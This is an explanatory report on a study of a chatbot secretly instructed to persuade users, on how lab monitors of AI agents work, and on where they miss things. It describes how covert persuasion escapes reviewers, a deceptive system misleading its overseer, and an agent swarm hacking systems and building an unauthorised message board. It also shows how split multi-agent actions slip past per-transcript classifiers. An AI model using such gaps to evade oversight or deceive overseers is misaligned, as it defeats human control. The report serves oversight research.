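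A single AI system can also spread its influence over time, so that no one conversation contains much of it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting to know a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

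Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero, but was about a tenth of the open one.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. When the chatbot did raise the subject, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits the earlier finding that AI's advantage over debaters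 came from the volume of its claims.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that, among people who received the covert arguments because of the secret instructions, the effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but opinions in the first group moved no further than in the second. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. It was larger among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, which may mean that the effect of brief mentions wears off before it can accumulate. That comparison is weak because it depends on what people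 chose to talk about.

So in this experiment, spreading the persuasion thinly also made it weak. Participants with the covert version were still slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they didn't trust it less or send it noticeably fewer messages.

Someone monitoring the chatbot would have found the persuasion hard to see in individual conversations. A reviewer who read 20 random ones would have had about a 50% chance (0.966²⁰) of finding no mention of basic income. Any mention they did find would have looked like an ordinary opinion. Combining the conversations might not have revealed the persuasion either, because the chatbot argued for basic income with users who opposed it and against it with users who supported it. Across all users, it would have seemed to present both sides. To see the pattern,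 the reviewer would have needed to know what each user already thought.

The chatbot's instructions, on the other hand, showed everything in one place, so an auditor who could read them wouldn't have needed any conversations. Velez and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. This should work best against a company that pushes everyone in the same direction.

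The results are less reassuring for an overseer who relies on AI to report on its own work. Chatbot users seldom bring up basic income, but the overseer of a warehouse robot reads about the robot every week, so a deceptive system would have many chances to mislead the overseer. It might also need to create just one false belief, on the day the overseer decides whether to approve the robot. The experiment measured political opinions, and its chatbot argued for a position without necessarily saying anything false. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot falls between the two, because users could inspect its arguments but not the reason it kept making them.

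### What laboratories show their monitors

AI companies now describe monitors that examine much more than single actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described one such system in August 2026. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and "the full sequence of activity". The company's staff receive the most serious alerts and should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

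OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories including chains of thought" as a safeguard for its GPT-6 Astra model. A trajectory is the record of an agent's run, and a chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes along the way.

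According to these accounts, monitoring covers at least a whole transcript at a time. That should be enough to catch an agent whose report contradicts its own tool results. It is less clear whether any stage covers the transcripts of several cooperating agents together. A "full sequence of activity" could mean one agent's work or a whole team's. The hierarchical summaries that Anthropic uses to monitor customers combine many interactions, but usually only those of one user.

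The investigators' wide view is useful only if the classifiers raise an alarm first. A classifier that runs at every token can draw on earlier context, because a model's internal activity reflects everything the model has read so far in that transcript, but it doesn't reflect what other agents have read. If three agents each do something unremarkable, the classifiers may not raise an alarm, and the investigators may never look. OpenAI also audits ordinary traffic, which could find some of these cases without an alarm.

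Companies have practical reasons to monitor only some of their models' activity at first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Until the summer of 2026, the company focused on the uses it considered riskiest and left some training runs that involved tools unmonitored. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

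Reading everything together costs far more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the independent evaluator METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents, known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission. METR spent about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, on AI models to help with the reading, and still wasn't sure it could trust their output.

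Even that budget wouldn't cover every possible connection. A set of 1,300 transcripts contains 844,350 pairs, and some evidence might appear only when three or more transcripts are read together. An investigator therefore has to choose which ones to read side by side, such as those from the same task or those that mention the same file. This choice divides the evidence again, and a poor one could separate transcripts that reveal the problem only when combined.
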